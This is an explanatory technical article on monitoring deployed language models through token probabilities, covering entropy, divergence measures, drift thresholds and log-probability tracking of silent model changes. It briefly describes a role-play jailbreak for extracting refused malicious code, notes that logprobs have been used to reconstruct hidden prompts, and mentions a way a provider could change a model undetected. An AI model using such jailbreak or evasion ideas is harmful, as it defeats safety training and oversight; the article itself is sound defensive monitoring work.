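# Detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks from drift and low probability in language model outputs

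## Token probabilities and what a runtime monitor can compare

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its replies by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A runtime monitor is software that watches such a system while people use it and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Probabilities are convenient to monitor because the model already computes them, and an operator can record them during validation (the testing before release) as a baseline for later comparison. Monitoring them could reveal false answers, successful attempts to get around a model's safety training and sudden changes of behaviour, if these show up as improbable text or as departures from the baseline. How well this works depends first on which probabilities the monitor compares.

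### From logits to perplexity

A model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. At each step the network takes all the text so far and outputs one number for every entry in the vocabulary, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

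These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The program running the model picks one token at random according to them, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Generating a 300-token reply therefore produces 300 distributions.

The temperature $T$ in the formula controls how strongly the program favours the most likely token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and at $T=1$ the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and everything else together 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and each city counts as one token.) At $T=0.5$, Canberra rises to 0.88 and Sydney falls to 0.11. At $T=2$, Canberra falls to 0.54 and Sydney rises to 0.32. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of picking Canberra approaches 1.

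The log probability, or logprob, of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability at $T=1$. Surprisal is the same number with the sign changed:

$$s(t) = -\ln p(t)$$

Canberra has a surprisal of 0.36 and Sydney one of 1.39. The unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and Sydney's surprisal is exactly 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal to expect from the distribution before anyone knows which token will come:

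$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here the entropy is 0.70 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.75 nats. (This treats "everything else" as one token. If the 0.05 covers many tokens, the true entropy is somewhat higher.) Surprisal depends on which token the model writes, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution, so it is 0.75 whether the model goes on to write Canberra or Sydney.

Perplexity sums up a whole text of $n$ tokens as the exponential of its mean surprisal:

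$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as surprising as a token with probability 1/4. This averaging matters for a monitor because a single surprising token can have little effect on the perplexity of a long text. For example, a text with 99 tokens of surprisal 0.1 and one of surprisal 6, to which the model gave about one chance in 400, has a perplexity of 1.17. Without the surprising token, it would be 1.11.

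The logprobs a monitor receives may not match the probabilities used to sample the output. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically compute logprobs at $T=1$ whatever temperature the operator samples at. An operator who samples at 0.5 would still get −1.39 for Sydney, a probability of about 25%, although users would see Sydney only 11% of the time.

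### What the monitor looks for

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or that isn't supported by the source it should be based on. One example is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives another from finance, in which a bank's chatbot misstates the limits of an insurance policy.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, if a model refuses a plain request for malicious code but supplies the code when the user presents the request as a scene in a play, the second prompt is a jailbreak.

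In a mode shift, the model starts producing a different kind of output. For example, a support assistant validated in English might start answering in another language, or repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit. The shift can happen within one response or across a whole service.

A detector built on token probability relies on a correlation that has to be measured for each kind of failure, because probability isn't part of what makes a sentence a hallucination or a prompt a jailbreak. The first depends on the facts, and the second on what the developer trained the model to refuse. The link to probability is fairly direct only for mode shifts, because a new regime of output usually is a new distribution over tokens.

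### Four comparisons

"The output was improbable" can mean at least four things, which differ in what a monitor compares, what data it needs and how soon it can raise an alarm.

| Comparison | What it needs | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A token against the model's own distribution | Logprobs of the chosen token and its likeliest rivals | At that token |
| One response's entropies against a stored validation sample | The likeliest tokens' logprobs, and entropies saved from validation | At the end of the response, or partway through with a running average |
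| A batch of production outputs against a validation batch | Many outputs from each period | Once enough new outputs have arrived |
| A text scored by a reference model | The text, and a second model whose probabilities the operator can read | Before the reply begins, if the text is the prompt |

**A token against the model's own distribution.** If the model writes Sydney, the surprisal of 1.39 exceeds the entropy of 0.75 by 0.64 nats. At $T=1$, entropy is by definition the average surprisal over possible draws, so a single excess mostly reflects chance, and the excesses and shortfalls tend to cancel across a long reply. A persistent excess suggests that the text did not come from this distribution, for instance because someone else wrote part of it. Entropy at a single token is available just as early. Moslonka and colleagues train a score on the contributions of the top-ranked tokens to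 the entropy, and a program can compute and display it while the model is still writing the reply.

To compare one response with a validation sample, the operator first reduces each response to a number, such as its mean entropy per token, and saves the numbers from validation. If 99% of the validation responses stay below 0.9 nats, a production response at 1.3 is unusual. The comparison is only useful if validation and production use the same model, similar tasks and the same number of logprobs per token. The number of logprobs is easy to overlook, but it affects the measured entropy because the sum omits tokens whose logprobs aren't returned. With logprobs for Canberra and Sydney alone, the entropy in the example comes out at 0.60 instead of 0.75. If the baseline used twenty logprobs per token and production returns five, the entropies can therefore differ even if the model and tasks are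 the same.

For most tokens the missing tail is small. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median probability left outside the ten most likely tokens was below 0.0001. They also derive an upper limit on the missing entropy by assuming that the leftover probability $Q$ is spread evenly over the remaining tokens that can occur. With sampling restricted to the 50 most likely tokens, as in their experiments, and ten logprobs returned, the limit is $Q\log_2(40/Q)$ bits, or about 0.002 bits at $Q=0.0001$. These results are reassuring for the typical token but less so for tokens where the model spreads its probability widely, which are the ones a monitor is meant to measure.

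**A production batch against a validation batch.** This comparison concerns the service, and it gives no verdict on any particular response. The operator takes two collections of outputs and asks whether one distribution could have produced both, typically with a divergence, a number for how far apart two distributions lie. An alarm has to wait for data. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent one fixed prompt to commercial services every hour and compared adjacent windows of 24 replies, so a change took a day to fill the newer window, though a large one could stand out sooner. (Their baseline was the previous day's replies; a validation batch could take its place.)

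The operator also cannot rely on checking whether today's logprobs equal yesterday's. Chauvin and colleagues explain that identical requests to an unchanged model return slightly different logprobs, because other users' requests processed at the same moment affect the arithmetic and successive requests may reach different hardware. The comparison therefore has to be statistical even for a fixed prompt. Real traffic complicates it further because the users' questions also change.

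**The operator can score text with a reference model.** This second model can read any text, whether prompt or reply, and give the surprisal of each token, even when the first model's probabilities are unavailable. Pesaranghader and Li suggest this as an inexpensive substitute for a closed model's own probabilities, but warn that it measures the second model's uncertainty about the text. If the two models differ in knowledge, style or architecture, the score reflects that difference too.

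These comparisons can give different results for the same word. If a model has learned the wrong capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.98, Sydney's surprisal under the model's own distribution is 0.02 nats. The entropy is about 0.1 nats, so the response looks ordinary or even unusually certain compared with the validation sample. The production batch matches the validation batch because the model made the same mistake during validation. Sydney's surprisal would be high only under a reference model that has learned the correct capital. If that model gives Sydney a probability of perhaps 0.02, the surprisal is 3.9 nats.

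### Measuring how well a detector works

All of these methods produce a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Recall is the share of bad cases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written ROC AUC) measures how well a score separates bad cases from good ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 1.4 and 0.2, and three correct answers score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A threshold of 1.0 catches one of the two hallucinations, a recall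 of one half, with no false positives. A threshold just below 0.2 catches both but also flags two of the three correct answers.

A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, bad cases tend to score lower than good ones, so a detector that flags high scores does worse than chance.

AUROC is of limited use for monitoring because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the bad cases are. If a service produces 10,000 responses a day and 100 are hallucinated, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 80 hallucinations but also flags 495 responses without hallucinations, so only about one alarm in seven is real.

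The meaning of an AUROC score also depends on what is being classified. Chauvin and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a batch of samples distinguishes an altered model from the original, while Moslonka and colleagues use it to measure how well hallucinated answers are distinguished from correct ones. A value of 0.9 would be a good result on either task, but a 0.9 on the first is not evidence that a method can detect hallucinations.

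### Who can see log probabilities

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines, or a company that serves a closed model, can read the full token probability distribution at every step. Customers of a closed model can see only what the provider's programming interface (API) returns.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a feature that gave customers the log probability (logprob) of every output token and up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. Two years later, Chauvin and colleagues tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a plain request, 164 (23%) returned logprobs when asked. Those from Fireworks and Azure gave five per token, xAI's gave eight, and the rest gave twenty. The models with logprobs included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, every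 available xAI model, and many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Access to logprobs has since narrowed for the leading closed models, especially reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate text before they answer. In *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI tells developers to omit the logprob parameters for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For the preceding family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameters unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even with reasoning off, support may be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and often got the chosen token's logprob but a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives.

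xAI has reversed its earlier practice. According to xAI's *Chat Completions* reference, models from grok-4.20 onwards do not support logprobs, and the interface silently ignores the request. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation lists the parameters as ignored for Claude in the layer that accepts OpenAI-style requests. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got the reply that its absence from the 3.X models was intended. It had worked on some of them: in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user described requests to two preview models that succeeded until one day the service rejected them. A monitor that depends on a provider's logprobs can thus lose its input overnight, and where the interface ignores the request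 without an error, the operator may not notice.

None of these providers gives a reason in the documents. One plausible reason is to protect trade secrets. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts and to extract parts of a proprietary model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is the exception among the large providers. Its *Chat Completions API* offers up to twenty logprobs per token, with separate fields for the reasoning text and the answer. The separation is useful because a model that has settled on Sydney in its reasoning will probably repeat it in the answer with a probability near 1, so the uncertainty will be visible only in the reasoning. A token outside the top twenty gets a placeholder logprob of −9999. If a program treats this as a real logprob, one such token adds about 20 nats to the mean surprisal of a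 500-token reply.

A customer of a closed reasoning model can work around the missing token probabilities by scoring the text with a reference model or, as Pesaranghader and Li describe, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Estimating Sydney's probability of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 75 calls, for a single position in a single reply.

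## Measuring divergence between production and a validation baseline

To compare a production batch with a validation batch, the operator counts something in each and computes a divergence between the two distributions. The operator then decides whether the divergence is larger than chance would produce, which is easy to get wrong.

### What to count

Tokens are the simplest choice, since a program can count them in any text without needing logprobs or interpreting the text. But token counts ignore order. "Canberra is the capital of Australia, not Sydney" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia, not Canberra" contain the same words, so word counts can't distinguish a service that gets this right from one that gets it wrong. Counting short runs of characters or words keeps a little of the order. *DriftGuard* (2026), which describes a system for moderating toxic comments, uses runs of characters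 for its broadest monitor and adds a second monitor for the change in the model's mean entropy.

An operator can also count only the first token of each reply. Many refusals open with the same few words, so a change in the refusal rate will often show up in these counts. First tokens also have far fewer distinct values than tokens overall, which makes chance variation easier to handle.

Response lengths and mean entropies are numerical. The operator can group them into bins and treat the bins as categories, or compare them without binning.

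Topics and types of response, such as complying or refusing, are closer to what the operator cares about, but a person or a classifier has to assign them, and the result can depend on the rule used. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate an invented borrower as a low, medium or high risk, with 100 runs per setting. The correct answer was medium. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the model sometimes opened with "High risk" and corrected itself a few lines later. It was therefore sometimes wrong when scored on the first label, but always right when scored on the whole reply. An operator who changes the labelling rule between validation and production could measure a large drift in a model that hasn't changed.

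### Five measures of difference

Let $P_i$ be the share of category $i$ in production and $Q_i$ its share in the baseline. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of production from the baseline is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(production ‖ baseline), is the average extra surprisal from scoring production outputs with the baseline's probabilities instead of production's own. It responds most to outputs that have become more common since validation. Swapping the two distributions makes it respond most to outputs that have disappeared.

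KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if production contains a category that the baseline lacks. If a support assistant wrote no German during validation, the KL is infinite whether it writes one German reply in production or a thousand. Operators often avoid this by giving empty categories a tiny share of the baseline, but the KL then depends on the share they choose. Suppose German makes up 0.1% of production. With a baseline share of one in a million, German adds 0.007 nats to the KL, and with one in a billion it adds 0.014.

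The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence solves this problem by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats. Some publications divide by $\ln 2$ so that the maximum is 1, and some then take the square root. The square root is a true distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly (Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann, 2015, *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*).

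Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

It is also the smallest share of outputs that would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other.

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether current customers still resemble those on whose data a model was built:

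$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (P_i - Q_i) \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Multiplying out the bracket shows that PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. It is therefore symmetric, but it becomes infinite if either batch lacks a category that the other contains.

For numbers on a line, such as entropies, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance needs no bins. Let $F_P(x)$ be the share of production responses with a value of at most $x$, and $F_Q(x)$ the same share in the baseline. The distance is the largest gap between them:

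$$D_{\text{KS}} = \max_x |F_P(x) - F_Q(x)|$$

If 60% of validation responses but only 45% of production responses have a mean entropy below 0.5 nats, the KS distance is at least 0.15. The KS distance is not very sensitive to changes in the tails of the distribution. If entropy rises in 1% of responses and the rest stay the same, the distance can't exceed 0.01, however large the rise.

According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring tools for language models have converged on KS tests for continuous quantities and PSI for categories.

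### A worked example

Suppose that during validation a model complied with 90% of requests, refused 8% and did something else with 2%, such as asking a question back. In production it complies with 85%, refuses 10% and does something else with 5%.

| Measure | Value here | Maximum | Symmetric | A category is missing from one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, production from baseline | 0.0195 nats | None | No (0.0153 in reverse) | Infinite if missing from the baseline |
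| PSI | 0.035 | None | Yes | Infinite |
| JS | 0.0042 nats | 0.693 nats | Yes | Finite |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 1 | Yes | Finite |
| KS | Needs ordered values | 1 | Yes | Finite |

These numbers all look small. (Dividing the JS value by $\ln 2$ gives 0.0061, and taking the square root of that gives 0.078, so it helps to know which version a tool reports.) By the usual reading of PSI, the operator has nothing to worry about. *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, by Yurdakul and Naranjo, gives the rule of thumb: a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher calls for action.

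But the share of "other" responses has more than doubled, and chance is unlikely to explain that in a sample of 1,000. If the production responses were independent draws from the baseline distribution, $2n$ times the KL divergence, where $n$ is the number of draws, would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories. Only 5% of such batches would exceed 5.99. The actual value is 2 × 1,000 × 0.0195, or about 39, which an unchanged service would reach in about three batches per billion.

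Each term of the sum measures one category's contribution to the divergence. "Other" contributes 0.027 of the total PSI of 0.035, although its share moved by only three percentage points, because both formulas weigh a change relative to the category's size. An operator who gets this alarm should read the "other" responses first.

The overall refusal rate isn't enough to identify why production differs from validation. Suppose the model refuses 2% of programming questions and 20% of medical ones. If a third of the validation questions are medical and the rest are about programming, the baseline refusal rate is 8%. If medical questions rise to 44% of production traffic, the refusal rate rises to about 10%, even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing production with validation separately for each topic would show that the refusal rate within each topic is the same.

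A divergence also doesn't show whether a change is bad. In a second experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the same Gemini model 50 times for the best music album ever. At the lowest of three temperatures, 90% of the answers were *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When the prompt began by saying that the user disliked that album, the share fell to zero and the JS divergence was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. This was the largest change among the dislikes they tested, and it came from the model doing what the user wanted. *DriftGuard* addresses this limitation by running other monitors alongside its general one, including one for a rise in predicted toxicity and one for the risk of missing toxic comments.

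A small divergence is no more reassuring, because a rare harm can become many times more common while barely moving any of these totals.

### How much divergence chance produces

The same chi-square result gives the divergence to expect when nothing has changed. With $r$ categories and $n$ samples, a chi-square variable with $r-1$ degrees of freedom averages $r-1$, so the KL averages about

$$\frac{r-1}{2n}$$

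For the three categories and 1,000 responses above, this is 0.001 nats, a twentieth of the observed value. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sample of a million, it is 0.025 nats. A token comparison can therefore give a higher KL when nothing has changed than the three-category comparison gives for a real change, so interpreting a KL of 0.02 requires knowing $r$ and $n$.

The operator can't simply subtract the expected 0.025 and look at what is left, because the formula doesn't hold for tokens. It assumes that every category is well filled, which a common rule defines as an expected count of at least five, and language doesn't satisfy this. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common. If token frequencies followed it exactly, about two thirds of a 50,000-token vocabulary would have an expected count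 below five even in a sample of a million tokens.

Gerlach and colleagues showed that rare words make sampling noise shrink more slowly as samples grow. A larger sample of text contains more distinct words, which raises the effective number of categories, so doubling the sample doesn't halve the noise. In a simulation, they drew pairs of samples, each of about 100,000 words, from a single distribution of English word frequencies. The JS divergence, scaled to a maximum of 1, averaged about 0.1 even though the samples differed only by chance. For a distribution without a long tail of rare items, samples of that size gave about 0.001. A standard test would wrongly classify the two English samples as coming from different sources. Better entropy estimators lowered the error but did not make it shrink faster with sample size.

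One remedy they suggest is a variant of the JS divergence that gives more weight to frequent words. Its noise again shrinks in proportion to the sample size, but it reacts less to rare words, which may be the informative ones for some failures.

Another option is to measure the noise. The operator pools the two batches, draws two new batches of the original sizes from the pool, computes their divergence, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the redrawn pairs are at least as far apart as the real ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Redrawing whole replies is safer than redrawing single tokens, because tokens in the same reply aren't independent. A reply about Canberra, for example, uses the word several times. Treating these tokens as independent underestimates the noise. Replies from the same conversation aren't independent either, so redrawing them separately can cause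 the same error.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

For a modest number of categories with many observations in each, the operator can calculate a threshold instead of simulating it. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, collects the formulas and extends results by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If the baseline comes from enough data that its error is negligible, and nothing has changed, three statistics have the same chi-square distribution: $2n$ times the KL, $n$ times the PSI, and $8n$ times the JS. In the worked example they come to 39, 35 and 34, so the choice among these measures hardly matters for a change of this kind once the operator has scaled them.

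Usually the baseline is a sample as well, and its noise adds to that of production. With $m$ validation responses and $n$ production responses, the statistic is

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

With 1,000 responses on each side, the statistic in the example is 17.4, still far above the threshold of 5.99. Reducing the validation sample to 200 responses lowers it to 5.8, too low to trigger an alarm, even though the observed shares are the same. Using the formula for a fixed baseline when the baseline is a sample causes too many false alarms. Ba finds that with five categories and two samples of equal size, this mistake raises the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 32%.

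These formulas also show why a fixed PSI limit of 0.1 works badly. With three categories and 1,000 responses on each side, a PSI above 0.012 is unlikely to be chance, so the limit is about eight times too high. With ten categories and 100 responses on each side, an unchanged service has an average PSI of 0.18, which counts as a moderate change under the rule of thumb. The proper threshold in that case is 0.338. Ba also works through an invented example of a banking chatbot that receives 5,000 questions in each of two weeks. Questions about account balances rise from 25% to 33% of the total. The PSI is 0.036, which counts as "a little change" by the same rule, but the calibrated statistic is about 90, well above its threshold of 9.49.

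A calibrated threshold controls how often chance sets off the alarm, but with enough data a trivial change will set it off too. With a million responses and a well-measured baseline, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point from "comply" to "refuse" is enough. Ba therefore recommends reporting the size of the divergence and its confidence interval along with the test result. The operator still has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

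Repeating the test adds false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate, a service that never changes has a 93% chance of at least one alarm in 52 independent weekly tests. Testing many quantities at once has the same effect. An operator can set a stricter threshold for each test or use a method that accumulates evidence from week to week. Accumulating evidence also suits gradual drift, which may never produce a large difference between two adjacent weeks.

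Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, use a different kind of calibration. Their system, ProxyDrift, runs at Microsoft in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users, whose messages the developers may not read. A language model inside the protected environment labels each query, and together with directly measured properties such as length and language this gives 21 dimensions, including intent and tone. Only the labels and measurements leave that environment. For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes the square-root version of the JS divergence, $d$, between production and an evaluation set. It then shuffles the evaluation set's shares among the categories 50,000 times, computes the average distance $\bar{d}$ after shuffling, and reports

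$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\bar{d}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the evaluation set and production have identical distributions, and 0 means the evaluation set resembles production no more closely than it would if its shares were randomly reassigned. A weighted average combines the 21 scores into one, giving less weight to dimensions that overlap.

This score measures closeness and has no false alarm rate. In the worked example, $d$ is 0.078 and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.565, so the score is 0.86, well inside the band that Levit and colleagues call "good". The score would be the same for a hundred responses or a million with the same shares. It is useful for comparing dimensions with different numbers of categories, but an operator who wants to know whether chance explains a difference also needs a test like Ba's.

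ProxyDrift compares users' queries, not the model's outputs. For the paper's main result, Levit and colleagues scored how closely an existing hand-made test set for creating Excel files matched a week of production traffic, and got 0.284. A synthetic set of about 1,000 items, generated to match production, got 0.917. The hand-made set made the product look better than it was. A language model acting as judge gave an average accuracy rating of 4.29 out of 5 on that set, but 3.71 on the synthetic one. A large divergence between validation and production can therefore occur without any change in the service, because the validation set was unrepresentative from the start.

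### From single tokens to whole responses

The comparisons so far use counts over a batch. An operator who can run both the validated model and the current one can make a more sensitive comparison by giving both models the same text and measuring how much their next-token distributions differ at every position. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes doing this with KL divergence or total variation distance to detect whether a provider has altered a model's outputs.

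KL has a convenient property here, the chain rule. If $P$ is the current model and $Q$ the validated one, the divergence between their distributions over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{E}_{t_{<j} \sim P}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid t_{<j}) \parallel Q(\cdot \mid t_{<j})\big) \Big]$$

The expectation is taken over text sampled from the current model, and both models then compute the probability of that text. Even a small average difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At that point, the current model typically assigns its own responses about 22,000 times the probability that the validated model assigns them.

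The average also doesn't show how the difference is spread across positions. The same 0.01 could come from a tiny shift at each of the 1,000 positions, or from 0.5 nats at each of 20 positions and no change elsewhere. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team found a pattern like the second in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). On math competition problems, they compared the model Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They used JS because it stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence in one trained version, and more than 98% in another, SimpleRL. On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response.

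These few positions accounted for the improvement from training. The team had the original model write the solutions but used SimpleRL's token wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the same as SimpleRL's. In the reverse experiment, inserting about 29 tokens per response from the original model lowered SimpleRL's accuracy back to 8%. Most of these inserted tokens looked reasonable on their own, but they led to errors in the rest of the solution.

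So the mean divergence can be close to zero even when what the model can do has changed a lot. For SimpleRL, even the 98th percentile would be close to zero, so an operator would have to record the largest values in each response, and preferably their positions. But when the team compared the same base model with a version trained to imitate example solutions, the divergence was spread much more widely.

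Divergence can also be large before a more important change, such as a gain in accuracy, is complete. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models further on German medical text and tracked the JS divergence between each model's output tokens and those of its original version. In the models where the trend was clear, the divergence reached 90% of its eventual level after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, while accuracy on medical questions took 3.5 billion. The estimates for individual models are imprecise, but ratings of the answers show the same pattern. Clarity and other aspects of style levelled off early while factual quality kept improving, so the divergence mostly reflected the change in style.

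## Mode shifts in a deployed service and within one response

New model weights, a new system prompt (the operator's instructions that precede every conversation) or a fault in the serving software can shift a service into a different mode. Comparing batches of production outputs can reveal the shift, but the batches also differ when users ask different questions. Sending the same prompt every time removes that source of variation, and outside customers can do it too.

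### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues call their version of this log probability tracking, or LT. It has five steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Collect $N$ replies from each of two periods.
2. Fill the gaps. Because the lists are short, some tokens appear in one reply but not in another. A missing token gets the lowest logprob in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.
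3. Average each token's logprob over the replies from each period, giving $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average it over all $k$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Run a permutation test, the pooling and redrawing described in the previous section, to check whether chance could explain $S$.

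Suppose the log probabilities of three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 yesterday, and −0.52, −1.50 and −3.02 today. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, so their mean, $S$, is 0.08. If redrawing the replies almost never gives an $S$ above 0.03, something has changed.

Unlike KL, $S$ counts every listed token equally, whether its probability is 0.1% or 50%. This makes the test sensitive to changes that no user would notice. The choice of prompt hardly matters, because further training or compression usually alters weights throughout the model. Among 16 prompts, the longest raised the AUROC by only about 0.01 over the shortest. A provider could still escape detection with a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes replies end sooner.

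The permutation test is necessary because identical requests return slightly different logprobs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes simultaneous requests together as a batch, and the batch size can change how the software divides up the additions. Thinking Machines points out that an identical batch normally gives identical results, contrary to the common explanation that the noise comes from processor cores finishing in random order. Since batch size, and therefore the noise, depends on how busy the server is, a window of 24 hourly samples helps by covering a full daily cycle.

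These rounding differences usually change the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three open-weight models with and without a cache of earlier calculations, which mathematically should make no difference. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two versions always produced different texts, even when the program always picked the most likely token. The texts tended to diverge where the model was uncertain. With 32-bit arithmetic, the differences in the text disappeared.

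### How small a change it can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 slightly altered models, with 58 variants of each of five open-weight models. They fine-tuned some variants on 1 to 512 real conversations, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In others they deleted weights or added random noise. Each test compared ten samples per prompt from the original with ten from a variant, and for LT they mixed in unrelated requests to imitate a busy server.

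| Method | What it compares | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT | Logprobs of one token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (MET) | Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices. LT is far cheaper than the algebra questions, but their intervals overlap, so the averages don't establish that LT detects more. LT has a clearer lead on the smallest changes. It kept an AUROC of at least 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was missing, while the algebra test reached that level only when one in 16 was missing, and MET only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA changes. In the smallest Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far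 as one step of ordinary training.

The team then ran LT on 189 live endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They couldn't know when a provider had changed something, so they flagged a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, where customers might expect a provider to keep running the same published weights. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints was flagged.

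An $S$ of 1.0 means that logprobs moved by one nat on average, so the typical listed token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. A single training step would probably move them far less, so TinyChange's sensitivity doesn't carry over to the live results. No one outside the providers knows how many of the 37 alarms were false. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

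### Detecting changes without logprobs

Now that several large providers have withdrawn logprobs, LT has fewer places to run. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the text of the replies. They look for "border inputs", prompts after which two tokens tie for first place. The softmax formula shows why such prompts are useful. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

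$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

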